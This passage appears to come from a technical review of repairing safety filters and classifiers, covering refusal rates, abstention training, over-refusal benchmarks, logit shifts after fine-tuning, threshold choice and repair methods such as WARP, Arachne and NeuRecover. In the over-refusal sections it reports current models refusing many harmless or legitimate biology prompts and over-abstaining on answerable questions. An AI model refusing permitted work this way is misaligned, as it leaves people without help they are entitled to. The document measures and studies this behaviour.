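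The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) adds that the increase wasn't statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A first stage that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't lead to a refusal. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, measured in a shadow deployment, where a filter runs on live traffic but users don't see its verdicts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same rate for harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and reports that this is an 87% drop from the original system.

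That comparison is inexact because the older figure is an increase over an unguarded model, measured on a different model's traffic and for chemical weapons only. The remaining refusals may also be concentrated in a few topics, even if the average is low. Sharma and colleagues say that the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and all the extra refusals were in them, an increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean that the filter blocked 38% of those conversations.

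### Models that learn to say "I don't know"

Abstention training has the same structure as refusal training. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes the usual aim, which is for the model to abstain on questions it originally answered wrongly and keep its answers to those it answered correctly. The wrongly answered questions form a repair set in which every correct reply is "I don't know", and the rest form the retained set.

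Brahman and colleagues' *The Art of Saying No* (2024) is an early example. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), it is one of several studies that used direct preference optimisation to make models admit uncertainty on questions they couldn't answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* warns that this kind of training can make a model abstain too much or too little. Lu and colleagues use 379 harmless prompts from *The Art of Saying No* to test for over-refusal.

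For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and gave models passages from an old copy of a wiki about the game. The old copy contained answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 concerned features that the wiki documented only later. They counted how often a model abstained on those 300 and how often it attempted the other 700.

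Models trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches them to decline when the supplied documents don't support an answer, attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, while the other models in the comparison attempted at least 78.7%. Because the comparison is between different models, the training may not account for the whole gap. Thakur and colleagues also found that instructing models to answer only from the supplied passages made them decline many answerable questions, so models can over-abstain without fine-tuning.

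When a score penalises wrong answers, abstaining every time can score best. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. Their score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and allows abstention. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the component released 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for a simple confidence filter, and 14.5% of the released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. On NQ-Open, another question set, the component also beat the filter but scored lower than abstaining every time.

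*Abstain-R1* (2026) applies an idea close to rationale-only training. Its reward for an unanswerable question depends on whether the model correctly states what information is missing, which a stock reply can't do. The trained 3-billion-parameter model abstained better than before and still did well on answerable questions. But the training also rewarded correct answers to answerable questions, and that alone would discourage constant abstention. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues got a similar effect when they balanced their resist-only training with valid corrections.

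### Over-refusal in current models

Companies now use far larger models than those in the training experiments, and they have had several years to reduce over-refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public tests to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the older over-refusal tests, the models made almost no false refusals. On FalseReject, a newer test, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts that its makers consider harmless.

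Models can refuse legitimate requests even more often in specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts written to be legitimate research requests. Across all models, 20.0% of replies were direct or indirect refusals, or 38.0% if softer refusals are counted. Three models refused more than half of the prompts outright.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. A model that judged risk well would refuse borderline prompts more often, so GPT-5.5 was probably reacting partly to the subject or form of the request. DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all prompts, which included requests with potentially dangerous uses. Their low over-refusal doesn't show that they can tell harmless requests from risky ones.

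These rates don't show why the models refuse. Companies don't publish their full training data, and a refusal may come from a one-sided repair, a deliberately cautious policy or a separate filter.

One result from Jordan counts against the simplest shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a risky topic comes up. He took 265 requests that models had refused, all for something usable like instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusals disappeared completely in 263 cases. A model using that shortcut would have kept refusing, so in these cases the models must have been responding to what the user wanted and not just to the topic.

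## Has the model forgotten, or has its output only shifted?

A filter that flags nearly everything after a repair may have lost the internal features that separate threats from ordinary messages. It may instead have kept those features, but its output layer, which turns them into a verdict, now favours "harmful" for every input. A developer can correct a shift in the output by changing one number, whereas damaged features need more training or a return to the old model.

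Accuracy alone can't show whether a model has forgotten a class or only shifted its output. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a network that correctly classified 93.2% of the images in one CIFAR-10 class. Subtracting 15 from that class's bias term reduced accuracy on the class to zero, while accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%. The network seemed to have forgotten the class, but all its features were intact. Raising the bias far enough made the network put many other images into the class. Changing one bias term is therefore enough to imitate forgetting or produce a constant fix, though the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning does.

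### Fine-tuning on half the classes

In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) investigated the damage that fine-tuning causes. They started with classifiers that could already recognize every class in a task, and fine-tuned them on images in a new style from only some of the classes. They took a network trained on photographs and fine-tuned it on half the classes in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, which contain artistic renditions and sketches. Its accuracy on the other classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

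A nearest-class-mean test evaluated the features separately from the output layer. It averaged the features of held-out images from each class and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%, when it should have fallen if fine-tuning had damaged the features.

They then split the model's prediction rule into two parts. For an absent class $c$,

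$$p(c \mid x) = p(\text{absent} \mid x) \times p(c \mid x, \text{absent}),$$

where $p(\text{absent} \mid x)$ is the total probability of all the absent classes and $p(c \mid x, \text{absent})$ is the share of it that goes to $c$. When the model had to choose only among absent classes, its accuracy on ImageNet-S rose from 29.6% before fine-tuning to 55.2% after it. It could therefore still tell absent classes from one another. The problem was $p(\text{absent} \mid x)$, because the fine-tuned classes now had higher logits on almost every image.

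Adding one constant to the logits of all the absent classes corrected much of this. The table gives accuracy averaged over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S.

| Model | Fine-tuned classes | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| With constant from the average logit gap | 80.3% | 30.5% | 55.9% |
| With constant from mock absent classes | 60.1% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
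| With best constant, chosen on the test data | 73.6% | 47.6% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuned on all classes instead | 72.4% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

According to Mai and colleagues, the result occurs because training pushes the output weights of all classes without examples in nearly the same direction. This lowers those classes' logits together and mostly preserves the differences between them.

Freezing the output layer made the features worse. Accuracy on absent classes in the nearest-class-mean test was 36.3%, compared with 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that a model with a frozen output layer can lower the absent classes' logits only by changing its features. If so, a developer who freezes the output layer to prevent a constant fix may turn a reversible shift in the output into damage to the features that no constant can undo.

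### From half the classes to one label

These results depend on the optimiser. With stochastic gradient descent, the fine-tuned models did well at every learning rate and weight decay that Mai and colleagues tried. With Adam and other adaptive optimisers, badly chosen settings noticeably harmed them, though small enough learning rates avoided this.

Some of the improvement also comes from the new image style, because the network learned about sketches in general from the fine-tuning images. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, the original model classified 65.5% of absent-class images correctly. Fine-tuning reduced this to 22.4%, and the best constant raised it to 66.9%, close to the original accuracy.

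A constant wasn't enough on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The fine-tuning images came from a short period at each new location, and the test images came from a later period. Accuracy on species absent from the fine-tuning images fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. When the model could choose only among those absent species, accuracy still fell from 33.9% to 27.3%. Mai and colleagues blame changes between the two periods, such as the seasons or animal migration. Failures that developers collect during one wave of attacks could have the same weakness.

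The study doesn't cover a repair set with a single label. The smallest set of classes in its main experiments was five of the ten in EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, and the improvements shrank as the number of classes fell. In a two-class filter repaired on misses, "harmless" is the only absent class, so $p(c \mid x, \text{absent})$ is always 1. The finding that models can still tell absent classes apart therefore doesn't help here, because the filter's prediction depends only on $p(\text{absent} \mid x)$, which fine-tuning damaged.

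Both practical methods for choosing the constant also fail with one label. The average logit gap compares the absent classes with the fine-tuned classes that are wrong for a given image, but with only one fine-tuned class, there are no wrong ones to compare. The other method treats some of the fine-tuned classes as absent in a trial run, so it needs at least two fine-tuned classes. A developer who has only misses therefore needs some harmless messages to measure how far the output has shifted.

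Later work on image classifiers partly supports Mai and colleagues. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) trained networks on a sequence of tasks while replaying some old examples, then fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to the frozen features. Replaying a few old examples kept the classes separable in the features, but the network's own output layer needed far more. Pre-trained networks lost almost nothing from their features. But feature loss was high when the kind of input changed from task to task, much as on iWildCam.

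### Evidence from language models

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a drop in performance after fine-tuning often doesn't mean the model has lost knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism for this in a setting close to a one-label repair. They trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. Answers about group A, such as home towns, came from one half of a list, and answers about group B came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

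The model soon stopped recalling the facts about group A, although nothing in the new data contradicted them. As fine-tuning continued, it recalled many of these facts again without being shown them, and then recall slowly declined. Recall had collapsed because the logits for all the old facts shifted in the same way, which raised the logits of answers in B's half. When Palit and colleagues subtracted each question type's average change in logits, the model recalled the old facts almost perfectly, and only the slow decline remained.

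Palit and colleagues found a similar shift in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were arbitrary, further training also partly restored the old ones, because the model had to learn each new fact individually and the shift interfered with that. When the new facts followed a pattern (the type of product helped predict its maker), the shift remained useful and the old facts stayed hidden. In a one-label repair set, a shift alone gives every correct answer, so by the same reasoning longer training shouldn't reverse it, though they didn't test this case.

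A related shift appears in models that process both images and text. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, fine-tuned such models to count objects. Some then used counting phrases in ordinary captions, like "There are 2 photos in the photo". As number words became more probable in captions, performance on other tasks dropped further (a rank correlation of 0.84). Some of the lost performance returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on a different skill, which would be hard to explain if the counting training had erased the underlying abilities.

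*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) provides the main counter-evidence. Yang compared 14 pairs of language models and measured how much worse the later model predicted ordinary web text. In most pairs, the later model was a further-trained version of the other. Adding a fixed bonus or penalty for each token recovered less than 10% of that decline in every pair. Combining this adjustment with a constant rescaling of all the logits recovered up to 36%, but only about 1% in models further trained on mathematics.

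When Yang randomly damaged a model's weights in a simulation, the combined correction still recovered 29% of the loss. Partial recovery is therefore weak evidence that a shift caused the damage.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Palit and colleagues estimated a separate shift for each type of question, while Yang looked for one correction that worked on all text. A single correction would miss a shift limited to one kind of prompt. Yang's models had also trained on varied data, which should produce a weaker common shift than data with only one label. Yang calls the comparison exploratory, and its models have at most 7 billion parameters. For language models, then, a shift is a possibility to test for each repair.

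### The ranking test

Developers can test for a pure shift without looking inside the model. A filter's ROC curve plots its recall, also called the hit rate, against its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless messages it flags) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a random harmful message has a higher score than a random harmless one. If a repair adds the same amount $s$ to every logit, then

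$$z_{\text{harmful}} + s > z_{\text{harmless}} + s \quad\text{exactly when}\quad z_{\text{harmful}} > z_{\text{harmless}},$$

so the order of the messages, the curve and its area all stay the same.

In the thousand-message example, the area is about 0.983 before the repair and after a shift of any size. Subtracting the shift restores the old filter exactly, including its 16 misses. The repair changes how many messages the filter flags, but doesn't make it better at distinguishing threats from other messages.

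To run the test, developers need held-out messages with both labels and the logits that the old and repaired filters give them. Probabilities are less suitable because those very close to 1 may round to the same number, which hides their order. Equal areas don't prove that the output has only shifted, since improvements in some places can cancel damage in others. For a stricter check, developers can set the repaired filter's threshold so that it flags as many messages as the old filter did, then count the verdicts that differ. The count will be zero if the output has only shifted.

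A lower area means the repair has damaged the ranking, and no threshold will fully make up for that. If the area is higher but accuracy is poor, the model may have learned something useful while its output shifted, so developers can keep the repair and correct the threshold. Mai and colleagues found this combination on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S. They plotted accuracy on the fine-tuned classes against accuracy on the absent ones for every value of the constant, and the area under that curve rose from 0.083 to 0.439.

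A complete inversion of the scores is also easy to spot, since it would turn an area of 0.983 into 0.017. But a shortcut based on a shared feature can go undetected. In the version of the example where all 16 misses share a word, raising that word's weight by 3 increases the area to about 0.997, because none of the harmless messages in the test contain the word.

A model can also give every input the same answer for reasons other than training on examples that all share one label. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) describes this happening with some random seeds when fine-tuning a language model on a two-class task. A model that gives every input the same label may still give them different scores, so the ranking test is useful here too.

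### When a lower threshold is the right decision

Sometimes a filter should flag more messages even though it is no better at recognising threats. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, flagging a message is worthwhile when its probability of being harmful is above

$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything with at least a 10% chance of being harmful.

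In the thousand-message example, the log-odds that a message whose old logit is $z$ is harmful are about $3z - 0.7$. From this we can calculate the best threshold for any relative weighting of false alarms and missed harmful messages. The table gives each false alarm a weight of 1.

| Threshold lowered by | Total cost if a miss costs 9 | Cost of a miss at which this threshold is best |
|---|---|---|
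| 0 | 164 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 123 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 161 | 40 |
| 1.6 | about 314 | about 240 |
| 3.0 | 757 | about 16,000 |
| 5.0 | 899 | about 6.6 million |

Fine-tuning on the 16 misses would stop at the best threshold only by luck, because the loss doesn't include how bad a miss or a false alarm is. A shift of 1.6, which fixes nearly all the misses, makes sense only if a miss is about 240 times as bad as a false alarm.

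Developers who want a stricter filter should therefore change the threshold directly and say so. They can choose the threshold from the ROC curve, state how many extra false alarms they accept, and reverse the decision without retraining. The model's features also stay intact. Ziegler and colleagues made this kind of choice with their strict injury filter. If developers call the same change a repair, others may believe that the filter now recognises threats it used to miss, and stop looking for a real fix.

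Changing only the threshold is harder with language models that answer in words. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) borrows the terms "sensitivity" and "criterion" from the study of human perception. Sensitivity is how well a model separates two kinds of case, and criterion is how readily it gives one of the answers. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, altered both.

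Changing the prompt is also imprecise. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts were AI-written and told them what share were. This mostly moved the models' criterion for answering "AI" and left their sensitivity about the same. But after post-training, five of six models shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as the stated share justified, and by different amounts for different texts.

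*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) instead steered models' internal activations to make them more likely to act, using strengths that kept sensitivity stable. Eleven of 16 models became significantly more likely to act, but only four also passed the study's checks that the effect was specific to the chosen steering direction and grew steadily with steering strength. If developers can read the probabilities a model assigns to its possible verdicts, setting a threshold on them is simpler than steering.

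## What do retained cases add to a repair, and what do they cost?

A repair set specifies which answers must change but doesn't constrain the others. Developers can constrain those by adding a retained set. Hsu and colleagues included one in a repair method called WARP, then measured the effect of removing it.

### The smallest change that satisfies both sets

WARP repairs a text classifier by changing only the weights of the layer just before the output layer. All bias terms stay fixed. For each case, the method computes a margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong.

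Let $\beta$ be the list of changes to the weights. A small change moves the margin of repair case $i$ from $m_i$ to about $m_i + a_i \cdot \beta$, where $a_i$ lists how strongly each weight affects that margin. For retained case $j$, the vector $r_j$ plays the same role. WARP looks for the $\beta$ that solves

$$\min_{\beta,\,\xi}\ \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \xi_i$$

subject to

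$$m_i + a_i\cdot\beta + \xi_i \ge 1, \qquad m_j + r_j\cdot\beta \ge 0.3, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The squared term keeps the change small. Each repair case $i$ should end with a margin of at least 1 but may fall short by $\xi_i$, and a large $\lambda$ penalizes that shortfall heavily. Every retained case must end with a margin of at least 0.3. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

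Suppose a filter has missed a threat whose margin is −0.5, and the repair must raise that margin by 1.5. A harmless message with a margin of 2 may lose up to 1.7, but one with a margin of 0.5 may lose only 0.2.

The formula for the new margins is approximate, so WARP applies the change, recomputes everything and solves the problem again. It stops when every repair case has a margin of at least 1, which took four to six rounds in the main tests.

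### A model that reversed its answers

Hsu and colleagues tested WARP on DistilBERT, a small language model that other developers had fine-tuned to judge whether a review is positive or negative. The repair set contained 108 altered film-review sentences that the model got wrong, and the retained cases were Yelp reviews of businesses. The researchers measured general accuracy on 2,000 other Yelp reviews that the model had classified correctly before the repair, so every error on these reviews is a broken case.

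| Retained reviews | General accuracy | Broken cases among 2,000 reviews | Accuracy on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 1,984 | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 942 | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 404 | 72.0% |
| 400 | 86.5% | 270 | 70.3% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 172 | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 84 | 64.3% |

Hsu and colleagues report that general accuracy collapsed to 0.8% without retained reviews, but they don't discuss how the model failed. The old model got all 2,000 reviews right and the task has only two classes, so the repaired model must have reversed 99.2% of its answers, which implies an inverted fix. A constant answer would have scored near 50% if about half the reviews are positive.

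Accuracy on the attacks also suggests that the repair reversed the model's answers. Just before the repair, the model got 20.9% of the unseen attacks right, so reversing every answer would give 79.1%. Hsu and colleagues measured 79.5% after the repair. The result is similar for BERT, a larger model. Its general accuracy fell to 1.1%, and its accuracy on attacks rose from 22.5% to 76.4%, close to the 77.5% that a full reversal would give.

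On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, DistilBERT's reversal was less complete. General accuracy fell to 15.0%. Accuracy on attacks rose from 37.7% to 56.5%, but a full reversal would have raised it to 62.3%.

Varied labels wouldn't prevent this, since an inverted fix satisfies any two-class repair set.

A simple classifier shows why a search for the smallest change can end up here. Let the logit be $z = w \cdot x$, and write the label $y$ as 1 or −1, so that the margin is $y\,(w \cdot x)$. The margin is negative for every failure. Subtracting $\delta w$ from the weights changes each margin by

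$$-\delta\, y\,(w \cdot x),$$

which is positive for every failure. In a one-label set, all the examples push the bias the same way. In any set of failures, all the examples push against the old weights. Other directions may help some failures and hurt others, so they partly cancel.

Setting $\delta = 1.5$ raises a failure's margin from −2 to 1, but the same change lowers a correct answer's margin from 2 to −1, which makes it wrong. Freezing the bias doesn't prevent this, because the change doesn't use the bias. WARP's updates in these tests were also of rank two, so they could alter the layer's output in only two directions, but they still reversed nearly everything.

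Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, report a result for ten classes that may have a similar cause. They examined digit classifiers repaired by an older method, which makes the smallest possible change to the output weights. The repair had to stop the classifier from giving its old labels to certain images that served as a hidden watermark. Any other label counted as a success. Repairing the classifier on one watermark image lowered its accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8% to 87.5%, and repairing it on 25 lowered it to 6.7%. Giving every image the same label would get about 10%. A network that stopped giving its old answers on all images would pass this repair and get nearly every digit wrong, but Fu and Li didn't test whether this happened.

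### What the retained reviews cost

In the simple classifier, one retained case is enough to rule out a complete reversal. With 50 retained reviews, DistilBERT's general accuracy was still 52.9%, about as good as guessing. The program requires those 50 reviews to stay right, so the model can treat them almost as exceptions and do badly on other reviews from the same website. Perfect accuracy on a retained set is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its old abilities, especially when the set is small. General error fell by about half when the retained set grew from 800 to 2,400.

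Accuracy on unseen attacks fell from 79.5% to 64.3% as the retained set grew. Some of this fall may not be a loss of ability, because an inverted model gets 79.1% on these attacks without having learned anything about them. Hsu and colleagues' figures don't show how much.

Increasing the number of retained reviews from 800 to 2,400 raised general accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered accuracy on attacks by 4.7 points. The larger set is therefore better unless attacks make up nearly half of the incoming text. With 800 retained reviews, the repair fixes more answers than it breaks only if attacks make up at least 15% of the text, compared with about 9% for 2,400. The general set contained only reviews that the old model got right, so these estimates slightly overstate the damage if the repair also fixed some ordinary reviews.

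Repairing on more failures raises accuracy on attacks but lowers general accuracy. With 800 retained reviews, a repair on ten failures reached 97.9% general accuracy and 33.2% on attacks, while a repair on all 108 reached 91.4% general accuracy and 69.0% on attacks. Hsu and colleagues conclude that enlarging the sets of failures and retained reviews together would improve both scores, but this is a prediction because they varied the sets one at a time.

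The choice of retained texts leaves a larger gap. The failures were film-review sentences and the retained cases were Yelp reviews. A model that reversed its old answer on film reviews and kept it on Yelp reviews would satisfy both sets, scoring 100% on the general set and about 79% on the attacks. Hsu and colleagues didn't report accuracy on unaltered film reviews after the repair, so their results don't rule out this partial shortcut. Unaltered film reviews would have tested for it, as would the altered ones that the old model got right, which made up about a fifth of the attacks.

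On the sentence-pair task, the retained cases came from the task's own training data, and the repair helped much less. Accuracy on attacks rose from 37.7% to 44.1% for DistilBERT and from 42.8% to 47.9% for BERT, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. That fits the suspicion about the film reviews but isn't strong evidence for it, since the task is harder and the researchers had only about half as many failures.

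### Cats, dogs and shirts

Retained cases can also fail to protect the class next to the one under repair. Sohn and colleagues tested this with a one-label repair, of cats that a CIFAR-10 classifier had mistaken for dogs. Their tool, Arachne, picks out a few weights in the last layer that strongly affect the failures. It then tries many combinations of new values for them and keeps the combination with the highest score:

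$$\text{score} = \frac{F+1}{L_F+1} + \frac{K+1}{L_K+1}.$$

$F$ is the number of failures fixed, $K$ is the number of retained images still correct, and $L_F$ and $L_K$ are the losses on the failures and the retained images. Ignoring the losses, fixing one more failure counts as much as keeping one more retained image correct.

Each run used five misclassified cat images and 200 retained images chosen at random. Over 30 runs, Arachne broke practically none of the retained images. On the 10,000 test images, it fixed 89.8 cat images and broke 5.7 on average, but it fixed only 13.2 dog images and broke 50.9. Over all ten classes, it fixed 106.2 images and broke 97.8, so accuracy barely changed.

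The gain on cats thus came partly from moving the boundary between cats and dogs. Sohn and colleagues write that Arachne shifts a model's priorities without teaching it anything. A random sample of 200 images from ten classes contains only about 20 dogs, and few of those look like cats. Arachne broke about 1.4% of the test images that the classifier had got right. At that rate, a typical sample of 200 would contain about three broken images. With so few, the search can find weights that keep those images correct and still break many dogs outside the sample.

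Fine-tuning on the same 205 images fixed more images and also broke more. It fixed 200.1 cat images and broke 92.0 dog images, but it also broke 89.2 horse images and 79.9 car images. Over all classes, it fixed 549 images and broke 452. The classifier was deliberately under-trained, with a test accuracy of 70%, so almost any further training would probably fix some images.

In *NEURECOVER*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this damage. Their tool compares the network with a version saved one training round earlier. It selects weights that changed a lot and affect images the network used to get right but now gets wrong, excluding those that also affect images on which the network improved. Its score uses the share of cases fixed or kept, not the number, because they considered Arachne's score too sensitive to the sizes of the two sets. For repairs of a single kind of mistake,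 they also counted the retained part five times as much.

The table shows how two such repairs performed on fully separate test images, with counts calculated from the percentages that Tokui and colleagues report. Retraining here means training from scratch on the old training data plus the failures and some retained images.

| Repair | Method | Misclassified images of the target class fixed | Images broken, all classes | Change in overall accuracy |
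|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats taken for dogs | Arachne | 113 of 339 | About 300 | −1.0 points |
| Cats taken for dogs | Retraining | 59 of 339 | About 400 | +1.2 points |
| Cats taken for dogs | NeuRecover | 16 of 339 | About 40 | +0.3 points |
| Shirts taken for T-shirts | Arachne | 292 of 415 | About 1,320 | −9.2 points |
| Shirts taken for T-shirts | Retraining | 38 of 415 | About 190 | +0.2 points |
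| Shirts taken for T-shirts | NeuRecover | 8 of 415 | About 17 | 0.0 points |

Arachne fixed the most cats and shirts, but Tokui and colleagues found that it tended to heavily damage the neighbouring class (dogs for cats, T-shirts for shirts). Retraining spread its damage over many classes. NeuRecover did little damage but also repaired little. On the cats, it broke about 2.5 images for each one it fixed, close to Arachne's 2.7, so its low damage there mostly reflects how little it changed. On the shirts, its ratio was better, with about 2 images broken per fix compared with Arachne's 4.5.

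Tokui and colleagues had to write their own version of Arachne because the original code wasn't public, which may have put Arachne at a disadvantage. But in a later comparison of 16 methods by You and colleagues, those that adjust individual neurons, including Arachne and NeuRecover, lowered overall accuracy by about 1% on average, while those that train the whole model raised it by 0.17%. None of the 16 combined the best repairs with higher accuracy and no side effects.

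### Penalties, constraints, replay and local edits

These methods protect old behaviour in different ways. Arachne and NeuRecover penalise damage to retained cases in the score they optimise. WARP uses hard constraints. Ordinary fine-tuning can use replay, which trains on a mix of old examples and failures. Fu and Li use local edits, which leave the old network unchanged and add a correction that acts only near the repaired inputs.

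| Protection | What it secures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Damage to retained cases counts against a repair | Enough fixed failures can outweigh the damage |
| Hard constraint | Every retained case stays right, if a solution exists | Similar cases outside the set can break |
| Replay | Training lowers the loss on old and new cases together | Answers can change in many unrelated classes |
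| Local edit | Outputs away from the repaired inputs stay the same | Most new failures of the same kind remain |

A penalty sets how many broken cases a repair will accept for each case it fixes. That ratio can suit a developer who knows how harmful each kind of error is, but in Arachne's score it depends on how many failures and retained images someone happened to collect. When Tokui and colleagues replaced counts with shares in a general repair of one CIFAR-10 network, the share of correct images that broke fell from 34.7% to 8.8%, but the share of errors fixed also fell, from 19.6% to 8.6%.

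Replay and hard constraints can be compared directly, because Hsu and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT on the same failures and the same 800 retained reviews. Fine-tuning all the layers got every failure and 99.5% of the retained reviews right, while WARP got 100% of both. On other reviews, fine-tuning did better, with 93.6% right to WARP's 91.4%, so WARP's guarantee for the retained set didn't lead to fewer broken cases outside it. WARP did much better on unseen attacks, at 69.0% to 50.2%, though some of that lead could come from the film-review shortcut.

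A hard constraint also helps only if the program has a solution. In one run with BERT on the sentence-pair task, Hsu and colleagues used 200 retained cases and restricted the update to a single direction, and no solution met all the constraints. General accuracy was 1.2%, and accuracy on attacks was 58.6%, very close to the 57.2% that a full reversal would give. Developers need to check that the solver has met its constraints before they use the weights it returns.

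Local edits rely on a property of ReLU networks. Such a network divides all possible inputs into regions, and inside each region its output is a linear function of the input. Fu and Li find the region that contains a failure and add a small network $h$ to the old one:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + h(x).$$

$h$ is the smallest linear correction that gives the right answer everywhere in the region, and it drops quickly to zero outside. Fu and Li prove that outputs don't change in regions that don't touch the repaired one, and that if the drop is steep enough, no correct neighbouring region becomes wrong. This rules out both constant and inverted fixes without needing any retained cases.

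It also rules out most of the benefit. Fu and Li repaired errors that a digit classifier had made on its own test set of 10,000 images. Repairing 10, 20, 50 and 100 errors raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The repaired images alone account for those gains, so the repairs fixed hardly any other test images. Fine-tuning on the failures alone lowered accuracy to as little as 67.0%, while retraining with the original data gave 98.1% to 99.0%.

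Local edits suit failures that a developer can describe as a whole region of inputs. In another test, Fu and Li repaired a small network that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. This was a one-label repair because the network must always output "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They tested its effect on the mirror-image rule, which requires "strong left" when the aircraft approaches from the right. Every region that had satisfied this rule still did after the repair, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original 97.9%.

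A rival method that changes the weights of one layer broke up to 8% of the mirror-image regions. When it repaired all 87 faulty regions, it broke none of the mirror-image regions, but the repaired model's overall accuracy was only 85.6%. A single check on cases with the opposite label can therefore miss serious damage elsewhere.

Each local edit adds weights to the network. The collision network had about 3,000 parameters, and each repaired region added 66 on average, so 87 repairs nearly tripled its size. For larger networks, Fu and Li apply the edit to an internal layer, where the guarantee covers the network's features rather than its inputs. You et al. also found that the method needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, so they could not use it on several of their models.

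Developers can also limit damage to the system's overall output rather than to individual cases. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2022, making their injury filter as strict as the quality of the filtered stories allowed. That limit made sense because the story-writing model could write another continuation when the filter rejected one. It would not protect users of a message filter, because nobody can replace a harmless message that the filter blocks.

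### Which cases to retain

The simple classifier from the WARP example also shows which retained cases matter most. To raise the margins of its failures, a repair adds some amount $c_i \ge 0$ of $y_i x_i$ to the weights for each failure $i$. The margin of a retained case $j$ then changes by

$$\Delta m_j = \sum_i c_i\, y_i y_j\,(x_i \cdot x_j).$$

As in the earlier training step, $x_i \cdot x_j$ measures how similar two cases are, and $y_i y_j$ is −1 when their labels differ. The repair therefore lowers the margins of cases that resemble the failures but have the opposite label. For a filter that missed threats, these are harmless messages that look like the missed threats. If each message has a constant feature of 1 to represent the bias, the formula also covers a uniform shift in the output.

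WARP's coefficients have the same structure, with an extra factor for how the layer's units respond to each text. Its program also gives an exact test of whether a retained case affects the repair. If the best solution leaves a case above its limit of 0.3, deleting that case doesn't change the solution. So a retained set of thousands may contain only a few cases that affect a given round of the repair.

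The thousand-message example shows how much the choice of retained cases can matter. Suppose the repair can only shift the output. A typical harmless message has a logit of −2, so its margin is 2, and retaining it allows a shift of up to 1.7. That doesn't rule out the shift of 1.6 that fixes nearly every miss but breaks about 290 harmless messages. Retaining a harmless message with a logit of −0.5 limits the shift to 0.2. Only about 40 of the 880 harmless messages that the old filter passed have logits that close to zero, so a random sample of 20 will usually contain one or none. Sorting the messages by score would find all of them.

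If the missed threats all contain the same slang word, the retained set needs harmless messages with that word, not just cases with small margins. These messages form contrast pairs with the threats. A message about an overdue bill without the word can't replace them, however close its score is to the boundary.

Some retained cases should have the same label as the failures. The formula gives a negative change for these too if their features point in the opposite direction from the failures' features, making $x_i \cdot x_j$ negative. This can happen with obvious threats that the old filter caught, and an inverted fix would let them through. Harmless look-alikes would prevent a complete inversion, but a flexible network might still reverse its answers on obvious threats if no retained case covers them.

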